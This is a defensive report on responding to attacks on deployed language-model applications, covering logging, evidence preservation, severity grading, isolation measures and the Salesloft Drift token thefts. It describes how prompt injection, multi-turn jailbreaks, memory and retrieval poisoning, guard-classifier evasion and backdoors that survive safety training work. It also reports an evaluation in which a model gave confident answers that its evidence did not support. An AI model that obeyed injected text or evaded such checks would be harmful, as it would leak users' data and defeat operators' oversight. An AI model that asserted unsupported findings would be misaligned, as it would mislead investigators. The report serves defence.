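# Responding to attacks on deployed language models: the options, their costs and when each can be used

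## Attacks on deployed language models and the phases of a response

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives by predicting one fragment at a time. Organisations deploy these models in applications such as customer-service chatbots, email assistants and coding tools. Usually one company, the provider, supplies the model and another organisation, the deployer, runs the application. Attackers target these applications to obtain private data or forbidden content, to misuse any tools the application can operate, or to make it unusable for others. Responding to such an attack, known as incident response, involves finding out what happened, stopping further harm, removing the cause and returning the service to normal.

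Guidance on responding to attacks of this kind is recent. OWASP published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* in July 2025 for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) followed in October with its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, which covers only what is specific to AI and leaves the rest to established cybersecurity practice.

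### The parts of a system and the attacks that reach them

The model receives one continuous stretch of text, its context, and continues it. For each reply, the application assembles the context from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, passages from documents and the results of earlier actions. Most attacks work by getting the attacker's words into the context.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page, email or tool result that the application reads for someone else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it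 for interview. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. The same text can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat the injection as how an attacker gets into a system and the jailbreak as how the attacker then gains privileges.

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, such as that the model is a financial assistant and should be concise. The application places it ahead of the user's text. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, a prompt injection exploits this combination of trusted and untrusted text to override the developer's instructions. The override lasts while the injected text remains in the context. It doesn't change the stored system prompt, so a new session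 is unaffected. In prompt extraction, an attacker gets the model to reveal the system prompt, and closing the session does not undo the leak. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider the leak minor if the prompt holds only general guidance on behaviour and serious if it holds credentials or private data. They advise developers to assume that outsiders may recover the prompt.

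A session is one continuing exchange between a user and the system, with the context kept for it. Direct injections and jailbreaks take effect within a session, and their effect ends when the application discards the context, unless it has already saved something or acted on the outside world. They can still be hard to detect in a long session. NIST describes an attack called Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and works towards the forbidden answer over several turns. Brodt and colleagues describe injected instructions that trigger a tool only after a condition is met, such as the user saying thanks.

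Memory is information the system stores from one session and supplies to the model in later ones. An attacker who gets an instruction into memory does not have to inject it again. In SpAIware, a September 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, a web page the assistant browsed planted such an instruction, and the assistant kept leaking data in later sessions. A month later, another demonstration used memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from GitHub pages the attacker controlled. If the application fails to keep users' memories separate, a poisoned entry from one user can also reach another user.

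The retrieval store holds the documents from which the application fetches passages to add to the prompt. It usually indexes them by embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. A poisoned document can sit in the store without effect until someone asks a question close enough in meaning for the search to return it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence and contrast it with poisoned memory, which the application loads into every later session whatever the user asks. A week without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the store is clean.

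Caches keep finished answers so that the application can reuse them without calling the model. If an injected passage shaped one of those answers, the application will keep serving that answer to people who ask the same question until the entry expires or someone deletes it. Summaries, support tickets, emails and code changes that the model produced during the attack carry the same risk because they also persist after the session.

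Tools are outside functions or services that the model can call, such as email, search or a database. They allow an attacked model to take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to judge the possible damage on that basis. Ending the session stops further calls but does not unsend an email or restore a deleted record. Some attacks move outside the language model entirely. In an August 2025 demonstration against Devin, a coding agent, a web page led the agent to run code that installed conventional remote-control malware on its machine. Clearing the agent's context would not remove that malware.

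Many deployers add guard models, which are separate classifiers that inspect prompts or outputs and block or flag them. Attackers evade these by changing the formatting, script, word boundaries or language of a prompt while keeping its meaning, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe. Each evasion affects one request, but the same trick may work again until someone changes the classifier.

The model itself is harder to alter from outside. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to copy the model or learn about its internals. This doesn't change the system, but the attacker keeps whatever they obtained. To change the model's behaviour lastingly, an attacker needs control over the training data or the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. NIST cites research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survived later fine-tuning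 and safety training. An attack on a live system can contribute to a lasting change if the operator trains future models on user conversations, so CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter the training data.

In a flooding attack, the attacker tries to make the model unavailable to other users, or sometimes only to run up the operator's charges. The attacker sends masses of prompts, very long inputs or requests that set off expensive loops of tool calls. The overload ends when the operator stops the traffic, but the operator still owes the charges already incurred.

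Persistence has become more common in the published cases. Brodt and colleagues tabulated thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They recorded persistence in none of the three cases from 2023, five of the twelve from 2024 (six elsewhere in the paper) and twelve of the twenty-one since then, although in one of those twelve the effect lasted only for the session. They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the counts indicate what attackers can do rather than how often they do it.

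### Why a backup or a patch may not end the attack

Operators can often fully resolve a conventional incident by correcting faulty code and restoring damaged files. The standard example is SQL injection, an old attack on websites. The attacker types a database command into a form field, and a badly written application passes it to the database, which executes it. Developers solved this problem with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the application's own command so that the database cannot execute the input.

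David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions or mark outside material as data, but these measures only make a successful injection less likely and do not create a firm boundary. The harmful input is ordinary language, which an attacker can rephrase without limit. David C does not call a full solution impossible, but sees "a good chance" that none will arrive and advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk.

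Fixes to code and configuration still matter, though each tends to close only one route. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, a July 2025 case in the collection by Brodt and colleagues, delivered its instructions through a web form for sales enquiries. Customer data could leave because the system still trusted an expired domain, which an attacker could buy for five dollars. Removing that domain from the trusted list stops data from leaving that way, but it doesn't prevent instructions in a later form entry from steering the model.

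Backups have other limits. A prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, so reinstalling the model from a clean copy puts back the same weights. Restoring a memory or retrieval store helps only if the backup predates the poisoned entry, and responders may not know when that entry arrived.

The behaviour is also probabilistic. CoSAI notes that a model will not in general produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt. One failed replay of an attack is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose an attack succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent. If a tester tries it ten times against an unrepaired system, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With thirty attempts, the probability falls to roughly 4 per cent.

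Finally, the traces can spread into material that no single backup covers. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, a malicious email caused an email assistant to copy the attacker's instructions into outgoing messages. The recipients' assistants could then retrieve those messages from their mailboxes. Restoring the deployer's own database after such an attack does not clean the recipients' mailboxes. In another demonstration, an attack caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to insert a backdoor that passed human code review. Brodt and colleagues found that attacks spread from the first point of compromise to further agents, users or applications in eleven of their thirty-six cases.

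### The phases of an incident

Security teams commonly divide a response into phases, following NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its 2012 edition arranged four phases in a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. These are Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (understanding risks), Protect (safeguards), Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on them) and Recover (restoring what they affected).

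The older circle worked when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and under the new edition, organisations should share lessons as soon as they learn them. Improvement, a category within Identify, therefore continues throughout the response. The table's functions follow the mapping by Nelson and colleagues, and its examples of work draw on CoSAI.

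| Incident phase | Work when the target is a language model | Functions in SP 800-61r3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List models, prompts, tools and data sources; log inputs and outputs; decide who may disable what | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Spot suspicious prompts or tool calls; establish which parts and users the attack affected | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
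| Containment, eradication and recovery | Isolate sessions or disable tools; remove poisoned material; test and restore service in steps | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity (review) | Reconstruct the timeline; revise prompts, controls and playbooks | Identify (Improvement) |

Nelson and colleagues treat preparation, which covers Govern, Identify and Protect, as broader risk management that supports a response but is "not part of the incident response itself". They also let organisations keep whichever model of the phases suits them, so the older names remain in use.

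Containment stops further harm, eradication removes the cause and its traces, and recovery returns the service to normal. If a memory entry has been poisoned, a team contains the attack by suspending access to the entry, eradicates it by deleting the entry and whatever the model derived from it, and recovers by switching the memory feature back on under closer monitoring. Containment alone is a temporary fix because the poisoned text is still in storage.

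### Incident phase and lifecycle stage

Authors use the word "lifecycle" for two different sequences. CoSAI applies it to the NIST functions, which describe the handling of an incident. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use it for the life of the AI system, which they divide into eight stages from data collection to deployment and maintenance. An incident phase is the point a team has reached in dealing with one attack, while a lifecycle stage is the part of the system's life (design, building, deployment or operation) in which someone puts a measure in place.

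Session separation belongs to both sequences. CoSAI lists session isolation among the containment measures for a model with memory, so responders use it during an incident. They can do so only if developers, at the design stage and possibly years earlier, gave each session an identifier and kept its context and stored data separate from other users'. If the developers instead pooled all users' memories without recording which session wrote each entry, responders could not pick out the attacker's entries by origin. They would have to search the whole pool, erase it for everyone or switch off the memory feature.

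The right action also depends on the part under attack. In a sample playbook for prompt injection, a written sequence of response steps, CoSAI sends the responder down a different branch for each way in: suspend the session if the text came from a user, filter or re-rank the retrieved material if it came from the web, and take the agent offline if it sat in the agent's own configuration. The responses available to an operator fall into four families:

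- isolating sessions and accounts, and cutting off tools;
- filtering prompts and outputs;
- cleaning up memories, documents and saved outputs;
- changing the model, rolling it back to an earlier version or withdrawing it from service.

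## Establishing the scope of an attack and preserving the evidence

To choose among isolation, filtering, cleanup and changes to the model, responders need to know how the attacker's text got in, which sessions and users it reached, which tools the model called, what the attack left in storage and whether it is still running. A mistake about any of these can lead them to choose the wrong measure. For example, suspending one user won't stop the attack if the malicious instruction is in a shared document.

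Ordinary security monitoring rarely captures these facts. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that when an attacker gets a customer chatbot to reveal another user's data, the network records only a successful request. Microsoft (2026) warned in March that prompt abuse can leave no obvious trace unless the application keeps suitable logs.

### Which record answers which question

CoSAI lists twelve attributes that an AI application should log, including the time of each action and the number of tokens used. The table lists the most useful of these, with the responders' questions they help answer and the main weakness of each.

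| What responders need to know | Fields to consult | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Route of entry | `prompt_text` for typed input, `retrieved_docs` for documents, results of `tool_calls` for emails and web pages | A poisoned memory may date from a much earlier session |
| Sessions and users affected | `session_id`, `identity` | A shared account hides the person behind it |
| Tools called | `tool_calls` | A tool's name without its arguments doesn't show where an email went |
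| What the model wrote | `completion_text` | A later filter may have changed what the user saw |
| Which model was running | `model_name/version` | The version doesn't identify the system prompt in force |
| Material written to storage | `tool_calls`, `completion_text` | No field is dedicated to writes to memory or the retrieval store |
| Whether the attack is still running | `timestamp`, with `token_usage` for flooding | Dormant material produces no events |

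Suppose an email assistant has forwarded a contract to an unknown address. The responder starts with the tool call that sent it and uses the session identifier to collect everything else from that session. The documents retrieved just before the call include a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction. The responder then searches every session for that page, finds the other users whose assistants read it, and checks what those assistants did next.

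Tracing back from a harmful action works when someone has already noticed one. In its June playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services, Microsoft (2026) recommends first establishing who used the system, when, and through which services, then what the system accessed, and only then examining detection signals such as suspected injections. This order suits a vague alert better, since there may be no single harmful action to trace back from.

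The missing field for storage is a problem when the application writes memories automatically in the background, because the log may show only the memories that the model saves by calling a tool. Developers therefore need to record each write as a separate event, with the session that caused it and the entry it created, so that they can later trace derived items. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance is more detailed than CoSAI's list, also recommends recording changes to permissions, the version of the system prompt, whether a person approved each tool call, and where each output was used, for example in a web page, an email template or a database query.

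An attack can affect parties beyond the users in the log. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) uses "blast radius" for the full reach of an incident, including other applications that consumed the model's output and business decisions based on it. Responders can trace these by session identifier only if the receiving systems stored it too, so they also need a map of which systems take the model's output.

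Timestamps show only when an attack last took effect, so responders should treat it as ongoing for as long as the model can still access a poisoned entry.

### When the log stops short of the answer

Many agent applications log only broad steps, such as planning or searching, and omit the individual operations within them. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through a case involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches a question and writes up the results. A user reports that a write-up contains false information. The analyst has three possible explanations: the model made the information up, someone manipulated a web page, or someone poisoned the knowledge base, the program's own collection of documents.

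The log contains the task, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model provider. The analyst can use these to rule out the first two explanations, but not to identify the poisoned file, which may be one of hundreds. The source code contains 1,895 function calls that could have brought in outside content, and clues in the log narrow these to 1,518. Checking them by hand takes hours and identifies only a line of code. To name the file, the analyst also needs a record of what that line loaded, which the application didn't keep. A log statement just before the call would have recorded the file's path.

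Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that narrows such a search by grouping parts of the code according to the information source they handle. In eight incidents across five applications, it led to the correct call each time. It covers applications whose steps the developer has fixed in advance, but not agents that choose their next step as they run. If the application did not log the call's inputs, Origin cannot recover them, and the analyst can only tell the developers what to log next time.

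Records can also lose their value when an investigator cannot connect them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, an agent had to cite the inputs it was relying on by short labels such as "in-3". The researchers then gave the logs to two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which earlier record the agent had cited. In some versions they withheld the table that linked labels to records.

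Without that table, the question could not be answered in 28 of the 64 cases, and the right response was to say so. Claude Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28. Twenty-two of those answers happened to match the complete record, so scoring only for accuracy would have counted them as correct even though the evidence given to the model did not support them. With the table restored, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. A simple matching program made no errors with or without the table, because it looked up the link when there was one and declined to answer when there wasn't.

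The study used one simulated environment and no human investigators, and the researchers removed the tables deliberately, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. The results are still a concrete reason to export the identifiers together with the records they refer to, the original user request and the order of the tool calls. Even a well-documented citation shows only which source the agent named, not whether that source caused the action.

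Text written by an attacker in the evidence can also mislead the AI tools that investigators use to read it. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) used text planted on a seized device to change the conclusion such a tool reported.

### Why a replay may fail to reproduce the attack

A replayed attack may produce a harmless reply, because a model's output can vary even when the input stays the same. The application normally picks each token from the likely options with some randomness. A different token early in the reply changes the text that all later tokens depend on, and may determine whether the model calls a tool.

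Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, and some providers also accept a fixed seed for the random choices. Yun and colleagues used both where they could, but caution that neither guarantees identical results from a model running on a provider's servers. For example, they used the one suitable incident they had to test whether removing an earlier input would prevent an unauthorised action. They ran it twice unchanged and twice without the input, and the incident did not recur in any of the four runs. Because it did not recur even in the unchanged runs, they could draw no conclusion about the input.

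By the time investigators replay the attack, the attacker may have edited the web page the model read, users may have added documents that alter the search results, and the provider may have updated the model. A replay that uses only the user's original question tests a different prompt from the one the model received during the attack.

CoSAI calls it essential to preserve the model's raw output. If the model told a customer to send a payment to a particular account, the saved reply may be the only proof of what the customer read. Investigators also need the full context as the application assembled it, the arguments and results of each tool call, and the settings in use. Yun and colleagues recorded both the model name they requested and the one the provider returned, which is useful when a general name can point to different versions over time.

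Replays are still useful for testing an explanation, and repeating them after a repair can show how often an attack still succeeds. Investigators should run them on a copy with the live tools disconnected, so that a successful replay doesn't send the email again.

### Copying first or containing first

CoSAI advises responders to take forensic copies before they contain an attack. The reason is clear from its own list of containment measures, which for a system with memory includes resetting the memory and purging conversation histories. Both stop the attack by erasing the evidence of it. The order of work is therefore:

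1. Copy the memory, including the time of each entry and the session that wrote it. Cached answers and open session contexts belong here too, since they may expire within minutes.
2. Copy the retrieval store and the state of its index. The documents alone are not enough, because a rebuilt index may return different passages for the same question.
3. Save the system prompt, tool permissions, filter rules and other configuration, with the version of the model. An operator that runs its own model should also copy the weights; a deployer that uses a provider's model can usually record only the version.
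4. Contain the attack, and write down each action and its time.

Responders must turn off automatic deletion first, or the system may discard old logs while they are copying everything else. They should also compute a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and record who has handled the copy.

Other guidance puts containment first. In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft tells responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also places immediate containment ahead of scoping. If an agent is sending out customer records, more may be lost every minute that responders delay containment to copy an index.

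Responders can resolve much of this disagreement by separating the measures that destroy evidence from those that don't. Revoking an agent's email access stops the leak and leaves the agent's memory untouched, as does blocking a document from retrieval without deleting it. The Isle of Man guidance recommends reversible containment, which will usually preserve the evidence as well. When data is leaving, records are changing or other users are at risk, responders should immediately cut off the route involved, then copy the evidence, and only then purge or rebuild anything. They should pause a running agent rather than terminate it where the platform allows, since ending the process may discard its context.

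If there is no ongoing harm, responders can copy the evidence before they act against the attack, with little risk. The decision is harder when only a destructive measure will stop the attack, as when responders can erase a model's memory but cannot switch the memory feature off. Ongoing harm then justifies losing some evidence. Developers can avoid this choice by building a switch that suspends memory and by taking regular snapshots, so that a recent copy exists when an attack begins.

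### What a severity grade can decide

OWASP grades an incident on five dimensions, labelled A to E, each scored from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix*, a later article that sets out a closely matching scheme, names the dimensions as the functioning of the AI, data integrity, operational availability, reputation and the effort of remediation. The highest score becomes the grade for the whole incident:

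severity = max(A, B, C, D, E)

In OWASP's example, an incident scores 2 for functional impact, 4 for impact on data and no more than 2 for anything else. The incident is rated critical because the highest score sets the overall severity. Averaging the data score with the four lower ones would make the incident look less serious than it is.

The grade then determines how quickly and extensively to respond. For a critical incident, OWASP's example targets are to contain it initially in under 15 minutes, eradicate it in under four hours and restore service in under eight hours, with executives informed immediately. A high grade also calls for a larger team, a deeper investigation and more aggressive containment, such as taking the system offline, while lower grades call for less disruptive measures.

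The grade is less useful for choosing a response, because the score doesn't include the route of entry or whether the attack is still active, and these determine which measure to use. For example, two critical incidents might both score 4 for data. In the first, an injected email caused an assistant to send a customer file to an outsider, and the responders have already revoked the assistant's access to email. Taking it offline will not bring the file back, and the urgent work is to inform the customers. In the second, a poisoned document is causing an assistant to leak customer data whenever someone asks about refunds. Blocking that document may stop the leak while the service keeps running.

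The formula can also underrate an attack that has not yet done damage. An instruction planted in the memory of an agent that can make payments might score 1 on every dimension until it takes effect. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore asks organisations to consider what the model could have accessed as well as what it did access. In its severity assessment, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also asks whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions. Both answers affect how much to switch off.

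OWASP allows organisations to modify its matrix. A sensible change would be to keep the five separate scores next to the overall grade and add the answers to those two questions. A 4 for availability suggests limiting traffic, while a 4 for data suggests closing the routes by which data leaves, and responders can't tell from the overall grade alone which score was high. Each score still requires judgement. Microsoft observes that wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong trivia answer, though the technical failure may be the same. Early scores also rest on incomplete scoping, so responders should revise them as they find more affected sessions.

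### The costs of keeping these records

Full logs take up a lot of space. An application that handles 100,000 requests a day, with 8,000 tokens (roughly 32 kilobytes of text) in each context, would need 3.2 gigabytes a day to store the contexts, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. If an agent calls the model ten times for each request and the log keeps the whole context each time, the total approaches 12 terabytes a year. Developers can save space by storing a document's identifier instead of its text, but then they must also keep old versions of the documents, because someone may have since cleaned or replaced the page.

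Detailed logging puts users' privacy at risk. People put medical details, business secrets and passwords into prompts, and a complete log gathers this information in one place, which makes it a target for attackers. AI services therefore often log little, anonymise inputs and delete records early. Microsoft acknowledges that these defaults limit the evidence available after an attack, and advises organisations to resolve the conflict between privacy and the need for evidence before an incident.

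As a compromise, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either a hash of each prompt with the time, user and model, or the text with personal details and secrets masked. Hashes protect privacy well, but investigators can use them only to confirm that someone sent a prompt whose exact text they already have. They can't read an unknown injection from its hash, and changing a single character produces a different hash. Masked text is much more useful because it usually preserves the attacker's instruction, though masking may also remove the email address the data was sent to. An organisation that chooses masking could keep the originals encrypted for a short period and allow access only during a declared incident.

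Retention limits matter most for attacks that persist. If an application deletes its logs after 30 days and a poisoned memory takes effect after 60, responders can find the memory but not the session that planted it. CoSAI recommends setting retention goals when the system is designed and rotating data to fit the available resources. Operators can delete full prompts and outputs early and keep smaller records for longer: session identifiers, document versions, tool names and the origin of each stored entry. These records take little space and contain less private material, but would still let responders trace the poisoned memory to the account that created it.

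## Isolating sessions, accounts and tools

Isolation cuts off one part of a system while the rest keeps running. Responders who know which sessions, documents and tools an attack has reached can choose how much to cut off, from a single conversation to a whole agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often many times in a row). Cutting off more of the system closes more of the attacker's routes but disrupts more people. However much they cut off, responders still have to remove the attacker's text.

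The table lists five measures from the narrowest to the widest. The speeds are estimates based on how such applications usually work.

| Measure | What stops | How soon | Who loses service | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a session | Replies and tool calls in one conversation | At the next request or tool call | One user | The attacker's account, shared documents, anything saved or sent |
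| Limit or block an account | Some or all requests from one identity | At the next request | Everyone who shares the account or address | Other accounts, stored text |
| Disable a tool | One kind of action, for all users | Seconds with a ready-made switch, hours if developers must change code | Everyone who uses that function | The injected text, other tools |
| Revoke a credential | Access for anyone who holds it, inside or outside the application | At once, or when the current token expires | Everyone whose connection relied on it | Data already copied, other credentials |
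| Stop the agent | All of that agent's work | Seconds, plus time to cancel queued jobs | All its users | Memory, documents, valid credentials |

### Suspending a session

To suspend a session, the application puts its identifier on a blocked list and refuses any request that carries it. Developers need to check the list before every tool call as well as when the user types something. An agent can work for many minutes on a single instruction, so checking only user input would let a hijacked agent carry on. Even with these checks, a call that has already left the application, such as a request to send an email, will usually complete.

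CoSAI treats the suspension as temporary and has a person review the prompt history in the meantime. The user may well be innocent, because the injection may have been indirect. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the operator can reopen the session. If the reviewer finds an injection, reopening the session would return the injected text to the model's context, so the user needs a new session and loses the unfinished work in the old one.

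Isolating a session works best when the harmful text reached only that session, for example in a file the user uploaded. It's weak against attackers who type their own prompts, because they can open another session within seconds.

### Limiting or blocking an account

A rate limit gives each account an allowance that refills over time, such as 20 requests a minute, and the application refuses or delays anything above it. Operators of language models also need limits on tokens, tool calls and total spending, because the cost of a request varies so widely. If each request may contain up to 100,000 tokens, an attacker who stays within the limit of 20 requests can send two million tokens a minute. At an assumed price of three dollars per million tokens, that one account costs the operator 360 dollars an hour.

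These limits have to come from ordinary engineering. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 41 papers that propose defences against prompt injection. None of the defences protects a system's availability, although other researchers have demonstrated attacks that trap agents in endless loops.

Rate limits also slow down attackers who need many attempts, but they don't stop an injection that works on the first try. A jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries takes about 50 minutes on average at 20 requests a minute, and almost 17 hours at one a minute. An attacker with ten accounts needs only a tenth of that time.

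Blocking stops the account altogether. CoSAI lists blocking by user and by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. An IP address is a poor way to identify a person, since a whole office may share one and an attacker can change it easily. Responders should also check whose account they are about to block. After an indirect injection, the account belongs to the victim, so blocking it protects their data but also locks them out.

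Blocking an account causes more serious problems when the account belongs to a company deploying the model. Many deployers send all their users' prompts to the model provider under a single account. If the provider detects abuse and blocks that account, every user of the application loses the service. If the deployer passes on a separate pseudonymous identifier for each user, the provider may be able to act against only the abusive user.

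### Switching off a tool

An application describes the available tools in the model's context. Deleting a tool's description makes the model less likely to call that tool, but the model may still repeat a call from earlier in the conversation. Blocking the tool in the code that executes calls is reliable, because that code can refuse a call whatever the model writes.

Responders can often restrict a tool instead of disabling it. For example, they might let an email tool read but not send, or send only to the company's own addresses. For agents, CoSAI recommends disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking for least privilege (giving a component only the access its task requires). Responders can also have a person approve each call, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) caution in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded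 people will approve unsafe actions. Approval therefore suits a few payments a day better than hundreds of emails.

Disabling the tool that the attacker used may leave other routes for leaking data. An assistant that can no longer send email might still run a web search with customer data in the query, or show the user a link whose address contains the data. A leak requires both access to private data and a route for sending it out, so responders can remove either one. If they block the routes, the assistant can still answer questions about customers, but they have to find every route. Withdrawing access to the customer database prevents further leaks from it by any route, except for records already in an open session, but the assistant can then no longer do that work. If responders are unsure that they have found every route, withdrawing access to the data is the safer choice.

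Developers can expose fewer tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple form of isolation in which, at the start of a task, the model chooses the tools it needs and the surrounding software disables the others. An injection in a document that the assistant is summarising then can't reach the payment tool.

### Revoking credentials

Tools use credentials to access other services. An API key is a long secret string that usually works until someone revokes it. An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password. OAuth commonly uses a short-lived access token, which gives access to the service, and a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, so responders have to revoke both.

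Disabling a tool stops the model from using its credential, but a thief who has copied the credential can still use it from any computer. Revoking the credential stops both, though how quickly depends on the service. Some services check every token against their records and refuse a revoked one immediately, while others accept an access token until it expires, which may take an hour. After revocation, users have to reconnect, and any other system that relied on the same credential stops working.

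#### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot for company websites, to copy its customers' data. They did not need to manipulate the model, because the tokens worked without the chatbot. The thefts are still relevant to attacks on language models, because assistants connected to other services rely on the same kinds of credentials, and responders would have to do the same work if a prompt injection leaked them.

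Salesloft, which sells Drift, described the attack in notices on its *Trust Center*. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated for Salesloft. Between March and June, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from it. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had used to connect Drift to other products. Google's own report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the main thefts from 8 to 18 August. The attackers exported support cases and other records from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts sales and customer data, and searched them for passwords and access keys.

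On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Administrators had to log in again to restore the connection. Salesloft said the incident didn't affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce.

That turned out to be wrong. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also held tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The revocation of 20 August had covered only the route that responders knew about, so Google now revoked the email tokens too and disabled the integration. Elastic, a software company whose Salesforce data was untouched, found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop, a security news site, and Google now advised treating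 every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask each customer to manually revoke the API keys they had created in other companies' products.

Estimates of how many customers the attack affected differ widely. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number of customers". Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that he knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Accounts from two victims, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks (*Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response*, 2025), put the number in the hundreds. This fits Larsen's figure better than Salesforce's description, although his total may include organisations that lost nothing.

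Revoking Drift's tokens did not protect the passwords and keys inside the stolen records. Cloudflare searched its stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers or staff had presumably pasted into support cases. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Every affected organisation had to do a similar search, which takes much longer than revoking a token.

The disruption grew as the responders disconnected more products. At 04:09 UTC on 28 August Salesforce disabled Drift's connection, and later that day it disabled those of all other Salesloft products as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them. Until Salesforce lifted the wider block on 7 September, sales staff could still make calls and book meetings in Salesloft, but their activity didn't reach Salesforce, new records didn't sync between the two systems, and forecasts were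 out of date or inaccessible. Salesloft then had to help customers reconcile the two sets of records before synchronising them again.

On 5 September Salesloft took Drift itself offline, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites for eleven days. On 16 September Salesloft restored chat and reporting and began reconnecting outside tools.

Mandiant's final summary, also among the notices from Salesloft, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. By those dates, the attackers kept some access for sixteen days after the revocation. Mandiant doesn't date their individual actions, so it's unclear what they did in that time. Google's report contains no Salesforce thefts after 18 August, but customers who reconnected promptly, as Salesloft had asked, may have placed new tokens in an environment the attackers could still reach. Responders should secure the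 place where an application keeps its credentials before issuing replacements.

If customers had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own IP addresses, they might have stopped the Salesforce thefts without disconnecting anyone. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Most of the attackers' addresses that Larsen and colleagues list were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so this restriction would probably have blocked them.

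Salesforce took the narrower approach in a later incident. According to its *Security Advisory* (2026), it noticed unusual activity through the Klue Battlecards app in June 2026 and disabled that app's connection.

### Stopping the agent

Stopping an agent ends all its conversations and background work while the organisation's other applications keep running. It is the right measure when the attacker's instructions are in the agent's configuration, because every session then starts with them. It is also justified when an agent with wide permissions is doing harm and responders can't tell which route the attack took. Taking down a whole service is a larger decision, and restoring it brings its own problems.

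The switch has to stop more than the chat session. An agent may have queued tasks, scheduled an overnight job or started other agents, and any of these can continue after its main process ends. Its credentials also remain valid, so responders should revoke them separately if an attacker might have copied them. If the agent has installed software on a machine, as in the Devin demonstration, that software keeps running.

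Switching off an agent takes it away from all its users at once. How disruptive this is depends on what can replace it. A shop whose chatbot goes offline can put up a contact form and expect longer queues, but a company that has handed its invoice processing to an agent may have no staff left who know the manual procedure. The organisation needs to prepare a fallback before an attack, or its responders will hesitate to switch the agent off.

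### CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection

CoSAI gives responders a way to choose among some of these measures. The branches of its sample playbook for prompt injection form the third of five steps:

1. A program scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
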